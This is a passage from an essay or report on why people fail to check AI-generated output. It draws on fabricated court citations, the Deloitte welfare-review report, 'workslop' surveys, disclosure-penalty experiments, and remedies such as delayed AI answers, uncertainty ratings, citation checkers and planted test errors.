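Adding readers can leave more errors, as this example with invented numbers shows. One person who knows the check is her job and catches 60% of the errors leaves 4% of the items wrong. Three people who each rely on the others leave 6.8% wrong. In this example, the three do worse than the one whenever each of them catches less than about 26%.

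Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, which could be because both members missed the same events or because working in a pair lowered each student's chance of noticing an unannounced event from 69% to about 44%.

The two problems need different solutions. Someone can assign the check to one person if people are relying on each other to do it, but a more diligent reader of the same kind won't help if they all share a blind spot. Three people who each read the cold-storage memo to see whether it looks right will all pass a growth rate of 10%, because it does look right. One of them would have to do something different, such as opening the association's report.

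Most teams probably have both kinds of error. Suppose that a quarter of the errors are omissions that no reader can see, such as the missing warehouse subsidy, and that each reader independently catches 80% of the rest. Each reader then still catches 60% of all errors. Three such readers would leave about 2.6% of the items wrong, and ten would leave 2.5%.

### From court orders to a government report

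Wilner wrote that the *Lacey* brief had almost led to the "scarier outcome" of his putting the false authorities into a judicial order. Within three months of his decision, two other federal judges had issued orders containing AI errors, though those errors came from their own staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* made public the letters in which both judges described what had happened.

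In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. The order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). Wingate explained in a letter that every draft opinion in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking tools. This one went onto the public docket before that review. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research, and the judge's order quoted passages that did not exist in the cases.

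The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that the people affected by the orders found the errors, and that both judges withdrew the orders. Wingate's chambers had a better procedure on paper than the *Lacey* lawyers, but a procedure helps only if it is followed. Readers can't tell from an order whether it skipped the review, because it carries the judge's name either way.

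Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for an "assurance review", a check of the system the department uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss their job-search obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited work that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references after the department had published the report.

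Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, wrote to Deloitte about errors in the report and the separate statement of assurance. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility "for the fact that appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It added a mention of generative AI to the report's appendix and agreed to repay the final installment of its A$440,000 fee, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*.

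These documents explain less than the *Lacey* declarations, because nobody involved had to state under oath what they had assumed. But they show that the false references got past Deloitte's reviewers and then the department. The department may have relied on the firm's name instead of checking, as the client did with the cold-storage slide.

The department published a corrected version in October 2025 and replaced it with another in February 2026, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). It isn't clear from the page whether the later corrections had anything to do with AI. The connection is clearer in a 2026 federal case in Nevada. Masnick's *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on Techdirt, describes lawyers who replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that cited more of them.

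### Why caught cases can't give a rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known record of AI errors in court. His database contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

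Charlotin generally includes a case in his database only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and he notes that the full number of fake citations must be larger. For an error to be included, someone has to notice it, a judge has to write about it, and Charlotin or one of his contacts has to find the decision. If the opposing lawyers miss a fake case, or the sender quietly withdraws the brief, the error doesn't appear in the database.

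The number of cases he records is therefore roughly the number of AI-assisted filings, multiplied by the share that contain a hallucination, multiplied by the share of those that come to light. Only the result is known, so a count of 2,000 could come from a million AI-assisted filings if 0.4% contained a hallucination and half of those came to light, or if 20% contained one and only 1% of those came to light.

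Charlotin told Robert that he considers the number of cases fairly small, and he doesn't regard hallucinations as a serious problem. Social Science Space notes that an earlier total of 719 could be called "just a drop in the ocean" of US litigation. They are right that the known cases are few, but that doesn't mean few others exist.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so he must have added many older cases months later. The decline could also mean that the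 remaining errors are harder to spot, since a misdescribed case is less obvious than one that doesn't exist.

The database can't show which lawyers are most careless, either. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, covers 114 US cases from the database that involved lawyers, with court orders dating from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices in these cases, about 90% were solo practices (50.4%) or firms of two to 25 lawyers (39.5%).

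Pfefferkorn points out that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so their share of these cases doesn't show that they are more careless. If they also make up 90% of the firms that file AI-assisted briefs, they are no more likely than large firms to be caught. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many such briefs each files. Small firms may have fewer people to check citations, while large firms may be better at finding and withdrawing a bad brief before a judge writes about it.

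Her figures also show that *Lacey* is unusual, since K&L Gates was one of only two firms in her sample with more than 1,000 lawyers. Half of the firms had a single lawyer, so many of the lawyers who were caught had no colleague at their firm to rely on. The sanctions record is better evidence about people working alone who check nothing than about how errors spread through large teams.

Pfefferkorn left out another 160 US cases in the same data, which involved people representing themselves. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. He includes suspected and disputed cases, so his total isn't comparable with Charlotin's, and he warns that his figures don't show how often each group makes errors.

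Finding a rate requires checking a whole body of work, including the parts nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for scientific papers, examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. The number of nonexistent references rose sharply after AI models came into wide use, reaching a conservatively estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

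Yin's method can't detect when an author misdescribes a real paper, so the total number of faulty references is higher than the number found. In the audit, nonexistent references were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams, which may mean that larger or more experienced teams catch more of them. Those teams may also use AI less, or include someone who knows the literature well enough to notice a title that doesn't belong.

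## What recipients pay for unchecked work and what they expect

A colleague, rather than a judge or an auditor, is usually the one who finds that unchecked AI output doesn't do the job, and then repairs it, sends it back or starts again. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, named output that looks finished but lacks substance "workslop" and tried to estimate its cost. A ten-page market memo that never gives the size of the market is an example. The analyst's memo on cold storage would not have seemed like workslop to her manager, because it gave him the number he wanted.

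### Two hours per document

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* presents a September 2025 survey of full-time US desk workers (BetterUp gives the sample size as both 1,004 and 1,150). Forty percent believed they had received workslop in the past month, and dealing with each instance took them an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes. Managers were more likely to report it than non-managers (54% against 38.5%). Workslop passed most often between colleagues of equal rank (40%), but some went up to managers (19%) or down from leaders to their teams (16%).

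Liebscher, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Workslop*, the research paper from the same project, that 38% of 962 workers had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, or about 2% of a full-time working month. Averaged over all respondents, including the 62% who received none, the loss is 1.3 hours, or less than 1%.

BetterUp's best-known figure is $9 million a year in lost productivity for an organization with 10,000 workers. BetterUp assigns a cost of $186 a month to each of the 40% who receive workslop, which comes to $8.9 million a year. On one page BetterUp calls the $186 a cost per employee, but the total is correct only if it applies to affected employees, as in BetterUp's infographic *The hidden cost of workslop*. Averaged over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 a month per worker.

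BetterUp also estimates that 15.4% of the work people receive is workslop, but doesn't say whether that average includes people who receive none. If it does, the 40% who do receive workslop must think that well over a third of the work they receive is workslop. If it doesn't, the share for the whole workforce is about 6%.

Recipients also thought less of the sender. About half saw the colleague as less creative, capable and reliable, 42% as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. Nearly a third would be less likely to want to work with the sender again. These effects can outlast the two hours, because a manager who no longer trusts an analyst has to check every memo she writes, even the good ones.

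### Only the bad work that people notice

According to *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025), the researchers' main question was about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low in quality or seemed to show too little effort. Respondents were guessing whether AI was used, so a bad memo that a colleague wrote without AI could count, as could an accurate one that seemed lazy. They also had to remember a month of documents and estimate the hours involved.

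Collins mainly objects that nobody knows what the recipients would have got without AI. Careless colleagues sent bad work long before chatbots, and the AI version may be better. The researchers also counted the time that bad AI output wasted but not the time that good output saved, so we can't tell from the $9 million figure whether AI makes a firm more or less productive. About 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop had made the sender seem more capable, trustworthy and so on, so Collins suspects that some of them answered carelessly.

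Recipients also can't report bad work they don't notice. If BetterUp had surveyed the manager in the week he received the cold-storage memo, he would have answered that he had received no workslop. He lost no time to the wrong growth figure because he didn't check it. The hours reported in the survey therefore depend partly on how carefully recipients read, and a firm whose staff read less closely would report fewer.

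More people admitted sending workslop (53%) than reported receiving it, even though one careless sender often has several recipients. Perhaps many recipients didn't recognize it, or much of it went to clients, or people were thinking of a period longer than a month when they answered about their own work.

BetterUp has a commercial reason to find that workslop is a large problem with human causes. In the infographic, it says that trust within a team reduces workslop by 61% and that confident, self-directed users of AI are half as likely to send it. It adds that neither comes from a better AI tool, then offers its services. Liebscher and colleagues found that people were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, worked for employers that encouraged its use, or felt less safe speaking up at work. These findings are all plausible, but they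 are associations from surveys and can't show that coaching would reduce workslop or that better models wouldn't.

Later surveys by the same partners covered nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain up to March 2026. According to BetterUp's *Workslop: What Canadian leaders need to know*, 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month. The complaint evidently extends beyond one survey and one country. No one yet knows how much workslop costs after subtracting what AI saves and what bad work used to cost.

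### Knowledge decay

Bad documents can do further harm if people keep and reuse them. In June 2026, Matthias Holweg of Oxford's Saïd Business School and the analyst Thomas Davenport warned in the Harvard Business Review of "knowledge decay" in companies that had committed heavily to generative AI. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* summarizes their argument as a feedback loop in which low-quality output piles up and degrades the information that a company works from. OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* quotes Holweg and Davenport as writing that when this happens in one process after another, the processes "start to deteriorate", and people eventually lose trust in them.

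In the cold-storage example, the consulting firm would file its presentation in a shared folder. A year later, another analyst asks an AI tool that searches the firm's documents how fast the market is growing. The tool finds 10% on a slide with the firm's name on it, and she cites the figure as the firm's earlier research. The error now comes from an internal document, which looks safer than a chatbot's answer. It is also harder to check, because the manager left the reference to the trade association's report off the slide.

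Each step in this story could easily happen, and court records show false citations passing from one document into the next. Evidence that whole companies are decaying in this way is much weaker. The $9 million a year in rework that The Next Web mentions matches BetterUp's estimate, which prices the hours that recipients spend on bad documents. That estimate doesn't measure whether a firm's records are getting worse. To find out, a firm could check random samples of its documents from 2022 and 2026 against outside sources. The newer sample could have more or fewer errors, since firms also filed plenty of wrong figures before AI, and their staff can now use AI to find old mistakes.

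### What Microsoft employees expect of a sender

Choudhuri and colleagues, who had noted how often AI use stays hidden from recipients, also asked recipients what they want. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees, then emailed a survey to 20,000 in July and August 2026 and kept 1,534 responses after screening. In an optional question, they asked what people considered good and bad professional practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". The researchers could classify 991 of the 1,018 answers. Two researchers approved the categories, and three AI models helped sort the answers into them. The table shows the most relevant categories.

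| What a sender should do | Respondents | Share of 991 |
|---|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 630 | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to judge it and answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Avoid moving effort onto the reader | 187 | 18.9% |
| Challenge the model's answer | 165 | 16.6% |
| Disclose the use of AI and how much it did | 118 | 11.9% |
| Keep a person accountable for the check, and fit it to the stakes | 87 | 8.8% |
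| Keep one's own voice | 59 | 6.0% |
| Say what one has checked | 48 | 4.8% |

One answer could fall into several categories. Respondents wrote in their own words, so the percentages count only the people who thought of each point, and more would probably have agreed if asked directly. The 95% who didn't mention what a sender has checked may still care about it. The order of the categories is more informative than the percentages. More than five times as many people asked for a check as asked for disclosure.

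Many also wanted the sender to understand the work. "If you don't understand it, don't share it," one wrote. Another described a co-worker who used AI to summarize a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct. A third resented a colleague who used an AI-generated legal analysis to argue with them about their own area of expertise.

The 187 people who complained about effort described verifying claims, cutting through needless length and redoing work. Some had asked a colleague a question and received an AI answer they could have got themselves. The extra work grows with the number of readers. If the analyst skips a 20-minute check and sends her memo to six people, they might each do the check, spending two hours between them to save her 20 minutes, or each leave it to the others, so that nobody does it. She notices neither outcome, which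 is one more reason the check may not seem worthwhile to her even when it is worth the effort for the group as a whole.

When senders don't explain how they handled AI output, recipients look for clues. Another 149 people (15.0%) wrote about this, and about half of them complained of stock phrases and formatting, such as long dashes, which they took as signs that nobody had reviewed the text. These are poor clues to whether a claim is right, because a sender can check every figure and still leave the dashes in. Removing the dashes or rewriting the text in one's own voice doesn't test its claims.

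Interviewees identified their most competent colleagues as the ones whose work they no longer had to verify. This trust saves a team a great deal of time, but it also lets AI output that a respected colleague passes on without reading spread widely.

The respondents all worked for Microsoft, which sells AI and has made it a routine part of their jobs. About 70% of those in the survey used it several times a day. Only about one in twenty of the people invited gave a classifiable answer to the question on good and bad practice, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to write one. Microsoft's staff may be more relaxed about AI than other people, which would make their demand for checking more striking, but they also receive more AI-assisted work than most and so have more to complain about. Choudhuri and colleagues think their findings apply better to other large technology companies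 than to small or regulated organizations. The respondents were also describing what they want from others, and many of them presumably send unchecked work themselves.

### "Please verify"

Fourteen respondents (1.4%) objected to colleagues who send unchecked output with a warning that AI produced it and a request to verify it. One wrote that it was "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Choudhuri and colleagues agree, arguing that such a label isn't really a disclosure because it only passes the sender's duty to check the work on to the reader.

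That criticism of the label goes too far. A recipient is better off with a warning than without one, as the associate in *Lacey* would have been. Sometimes the recipient is also the right person to check the work. If the manager used to work on refrigerant regulations, he can verify a paragraph about them in the memo faster than his analyst can. The respondents' complaint is strongest when the recipient knows no more than the sender, has no more time, and never agreed to do the checking.

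A more specific note might have satisfied them. Seventeen people (1.7%) would accept rough AI output if the sender was open about how much thought had gone into it. One suggested that the sender explain that the work is an AI-coded prototype, ask for opinions, and list what they will validate before the next version. An interviewee wanted the same openness from whoever assigns the work. That person might explain that a task deserves six to eight hours of thought and that AI should supply only the outline. The manager who asked for background on cold storage by the next morning gave his analyst no such guidance, so she could reasonably have thought he wanted a sketch.

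Fifty people (5.0%) rejected special disclosure or said the obligation lay elsewhere. Some found AI use too ordinary to mention, and one thought it irresponsible for people with access to AI not to use it. Others blamed employers who require or reward its use. One respondent agreed that attribution was good practice but said that everyone put their work into AI because the company told them to.

If nearly everyone in an office uses AI, saying "I used AI" hardly distinguishes one memo from another. But a manager can still act on a note of what the sender has and hasn't checked.

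### The cost of admitting AI use

Recipients may think less of senders who tell them they used AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that those who use AI at work both expect and receive worse judgments of their competence and motivation. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes the studies. In one, people expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they got help from AI rather than from another source. In another, participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who had other help or none. In a hiring task that rewarded participants for choosing well, those who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate.

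The penalty also appears outside office work. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors, some of whom said they used AI and others that they never did. Participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to make an appointment with them.

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied AI use in tasks ranging from communication and analysis to art. People who disclosed using AI were trusted less across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann found that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, but trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

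Exposure is therefore worse than disclosure, but it may never happen, while disclosure lowers trust immediately. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that disclosing AI use lowers a manager's trust in the analyst by 10 points and that exposure would lower it by 15. If she thinks only of her reputation, she will disclose only if she believes the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Her choice also affects honest colleagues. If only they label their work, the manager will check their memos most closely and accept memos from people who said nothing with little scrutiny.

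Some loss of trust is reasonable, since recipients know that colleagues pass on AI output they haven't checked. The problem is that recipients lose trust in the writer rather than the text. In an experiment by Rae, cited in *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted the quality of a text about equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but they thought the writers whose label did were less qualified and had made less effort. A manager who reacted this way to the cold-storage memo would think less of his analyst but still not open the association's report.

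### When the penalty shrinks

People who use AI themselves seem to mind less when others use it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment with software developers for whom AI is part of ordinary work. Some of the code came with a note disclosing that its author had used AI. The disclosure produced no detectable penalty, though the author's seniority did affect the reviews. In an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues, in which only 41% of the reviewers had adopted AI, there was a penalty overall, but among the adopters it was only 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero.

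The wording of the note may have helped, because it named the developer as the author and AI as a tool, so reviewers knew who was responsible for the code. Schilke and Reimann argue that people who admit using AI can be trusted even less than an AI agent working alone, because it is unclear who did what.

Familiarity with AI may not always prevent the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss, but still a loss, among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate. In the study of family doctors, the loss was larger among younger participants, whom one might expect to be more comfortable with AI.

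The size of the penalty also depends on what the recipient would otherwise have believed. Reif and colleagues compared AI users with people who had other help or none, and the study of doctors' advertisements compared AI users with people who never use it. But readers who are told nothing may already suspect AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with summaries of research papers. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about who or what had written the text. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers found summaries written by a person and edited by AI the clearest. As more people come to assume that AI was involved in everything they read, withholding a disclosure may become less advantageous.

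Senders often prefer to explain how they used AI rather than just label the work. Participants in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) generally felt this way because they feared that a bare label would make others think they had done no work. Some would tell colleagues but not clients. Freelancers have similar worries because their next job depends on clients' reviews. Choudhuri and colleagues report that *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that freelancers don't volunteer their AI use because they assume clients can recognize it, even though clients want to be told.

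Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, doubt that rules requiring everyone to disclose AI use would solve this. They used AI to classify 1,250 interviews with workers, artists and scientists about using AI at work. People who described protecting their ability to stand behind their work, for example by checking citations, outnumbered those who let it slip by 1.39 to one. Among scientists the ratio was nine to one. These ratios are rough, because the AI's classifications agreed only weakly with the researchers' own on this point. People were far less open about effort and uncertainty. In 82% of the cases that concerned effort, they hid how much they had put in or let AI obscure it, and in 93% of the cases that concerned uncertainty, they hid gaps in their knowledge or let AI obscure them.

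Knowing about those gaps would help a recipient most in deciding what to check. Van Nuenen and colleagues expect that under a universal disclosure rule, people would add the required labels but the concealment would continue. Even if the analyst labeled every email "AI-assisted", her manager wouldn't know that she had first heard of the trade association that evening.

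## What makes checking more effective

A label such as "AI-assisted" doesn't tell the manager what to check or make his analyst check anything. Researchers have tried other ways of getting people to catch AI errors, including traffic-light ratings, enforced delays and cash rewards. Any of these can backfire by making people suspicious of everything, so that they reject more correct output as well as more errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of how well people use AI has to measure both how often they catch its errors and how often they leave its correct output alone.

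In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a richer display made people follow AI advice more often but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. The advice was right 75% of the time. One group followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, while a group with a richer display followed 77.4% of the correct advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. Across all groups, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so an employer who counted only overrides might have mistaken them for careful checking.

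### A traffic light for physicians

Qazi and colleagues' first trial showed that planted errors harm physicians' diagnoses. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of them.

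The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numeric rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three AI models, which the trial's registry entry lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was the model that had supplied the advice. Under the registered plan, the light turned red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

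The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points (P = 0.016). The benefit is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from slight to large.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't separate the effect on correct advice from the effect on incorrect advice. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed recommendations, the physicians gained about 15 points on those cases. But they could also have gained 20 points there and lost 5 on the other three, because a red or orange light discouraged them from following good advice. In a hospital where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points, while the second would lower it by 2.5.

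The treatment group got the benchmark accuracy and the lights together, so the trial can't show which helped. An accuracy figure may not help much by itself. The students in Skitka's first flight simulation thought their automated aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Telling them the true figure might have made them trust the aid more.

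Warnings can help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about one type of sample, then classified more without it. A warning that the AI could err made people less likely to adopt its mistake. But Skitka's students had also been warned, so warnings don't always work.

### When the rating is wrong

The errors in the physicians' trial may have been unusually easy for the rating models to spot. The researchers had written them into the advice, so the models were judging mistakes they hadn't made themselves. Models share many of their natural errors, and a rating is less likely to reveal those. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85%, and two of the three models share a mistake and rate it 95%. The light then turns red only if the third model rates it below 65%.

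A rating can also make people less careful about whatever it doesn't flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer catches 40% of errors without ratings. With ratings, she catches 80% of flagged errors but only 10% of the others, because she has mostly stopped checking what isn't flagged. She then catches 59% of all errors if the ratings flag 70% of them, but only 31% if they flag 30%, which is worse than having no ratings. The break-even point is about 43%, so a firm would need to know what share of real errors its ratings flag before relying on them.

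*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking the phrases a model is unsure of, acknowledges this danger. Readers may reasonably assume that someone has checked the unmarked text, although nobody has. Methods that look for inconsistent answers are weakest when a model makes the same false claim every time, as it might with the memo's "10% a year".

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

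Several researchers have tried holding back the AI's answer so that people can't simply copy it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this on 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. This technique, called "cognitive forcing", is meant to interrupt people's mental shortcuts so that they think. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

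| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people answer first, wait, or click a button before seeing the AI's suggestion helped them resist bad advice, although they still did worse than people without AI on meals where the AI gave bad advice. Their overall results did not improve significantly. The averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which would have cancelled out most of the gain. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking. The interventions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

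Even experts who answer before seeing the AI's answer may then revise theirs toward it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, so someone who started at 40% and saw 60% would typically end up near 50%. They did so whether the AI's estimate would make theirs better or worse, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

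In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases, seeing the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored well by itself and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the results are weak evidence on whether answering first helps people catch mistakes.

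The clinicians also influenced the AI. When they entered their own three diagnoses first, all three reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the analyst makes her own estimate of market growth, she should keep it out of her request to the model.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI each answer a question without seeing the other's response. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice and letting them decide.

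The procedure catches fewer AI errors than ordinary advice does. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It still did better overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure was about 10 points more accurate. If those differences hold, it should beat ordinary advice whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It suits questions with a few fixed answers, because two people who separately research something like the growth of the cold-storage market will rarely arrive at the same figure, even if both do good work.

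### Rewards and accountability

Rewards and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants whether the chatbot was right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also tested paying people for accuracy. Without payment, people declined to answer 35% of the time when they had no AI advice and 1% of the time when they had it. Payment raised the rate among people with AI advice to only 7%. It did improve their accuracy, because they overrode the advice more often. Overriding more often helps only when enough of the advice is wrong, so the same incentive could reduce accuracy with a better model.

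Holding people accountable costs less than paying them, but the results are mixed. Accountability reduced errors among students in Skitka's study, but *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect when experimenters imposed it on professional pilots. One explanation is that pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more accountable.

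*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to the idea that people check AI output better when they know the subject and have a stake in the task. Nine of 13 studies found automation bias, and five of those nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks from their own fields. Professionals may therefore need less encouragement to care than experiments suggest, and may gain more from having time to check and knowing exactly what to check.

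### Sources and marked uncertainty

Many AI tools now list sources beside their answers, which is useful if people open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked questions and received AI answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others came at random from earlier questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who opened a citation reported less trust, perhaps because they disliked what they found or already had doubts.

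The memo's reference to the trade association probably made the 10% look researched to the analyst in the same way.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes research in which showing sources helped people accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones, while explanations increased trust in both. It also cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, though the effect depends on the wording.

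Marking uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words raised people's agreement with the AI without making them better at detecting errors. Marking the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

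A more promising approach is to make checking easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An AI tool could show the supporting sentence beside each figure, with a page number and a link. The analyst could then check the growth rate in seconds instead of searching an 80-page report. The tool has to copy the sentence straight from the document, because a model can also invent a quotation.

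### Automatic citation checkers

A citation checker can look up each source in a database to see whether it exists, and it can compare the source with the claim it is cited for. The lookup is quick and dependable if the database is complete, and it would have exposed the nonexistent cases in *Lacey*. The comparison requires judgment, so most tools use an AI model, which may misread the source.

The economists Fahn and Li, in an essay on workslop, cite evidence that people check less carefully when an algorithm has done an initial check. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* raises a related concern about software that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. A result such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and may influence a teacher before she has read the essay, even if she knows the software can be wrong.

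Checking software should report exactly what it did. A lawyer who reads "All 27 citations exist; none compared with the brief" knows she still has to compare them, a step she might skip if she saw only a green tick and "Citations verified."

### Planting errors on purpose

A firm can test whether its reviewers are actually checking by planting errors in the drafts they review. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A manager could change 20 figures across a quarter's drafts, keep a private list of the changes, and count how many the reviewers catch.

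Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and find six real ones, the drafts probably contained about ten real errors, four of which got through. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Planting obvious errors, such as growth of 100% a year, would make the reviewers look much better than they are. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

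The manager should also count how many correct figures the reviewers change, since a reviewer could score well on planted errors by questioning everything. The manager must remove every planted error before a document goes out, or the test could pass errors on to the recipients.

Occasional tests also expose reviewers to errors more often. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, so the tests might keep reviewers alert as models improve and make fewer errors. This has not yet been shown for AI output.

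### What a team can arrange

The *Lacey* lawyers could have prevented most of their trouble by assigning one person to look up all 27 citations. The instruction has to specify the person, the task and a time before the deadline. The others can then look for other problems, such as weak arguments or missing facts.

The checker should record what she checked, what she compared it with, and what she left unchecked. A colleague with ten spare minutes can then start where she stopped. If someone later finds that the association's report was wrong, the firm can also identify every other figure that came from it.

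Checking a figure against its source works only if the source stays with the figure. A manager who copies "10% a year" onto a slide should copy the reference into the notes below it, and a finance director's spreadsheet should have a column for sources. An analyst who finds the slide a year later could then open the original report. Keeping the source makes the next check easier, though it doesn't make the figure correct.

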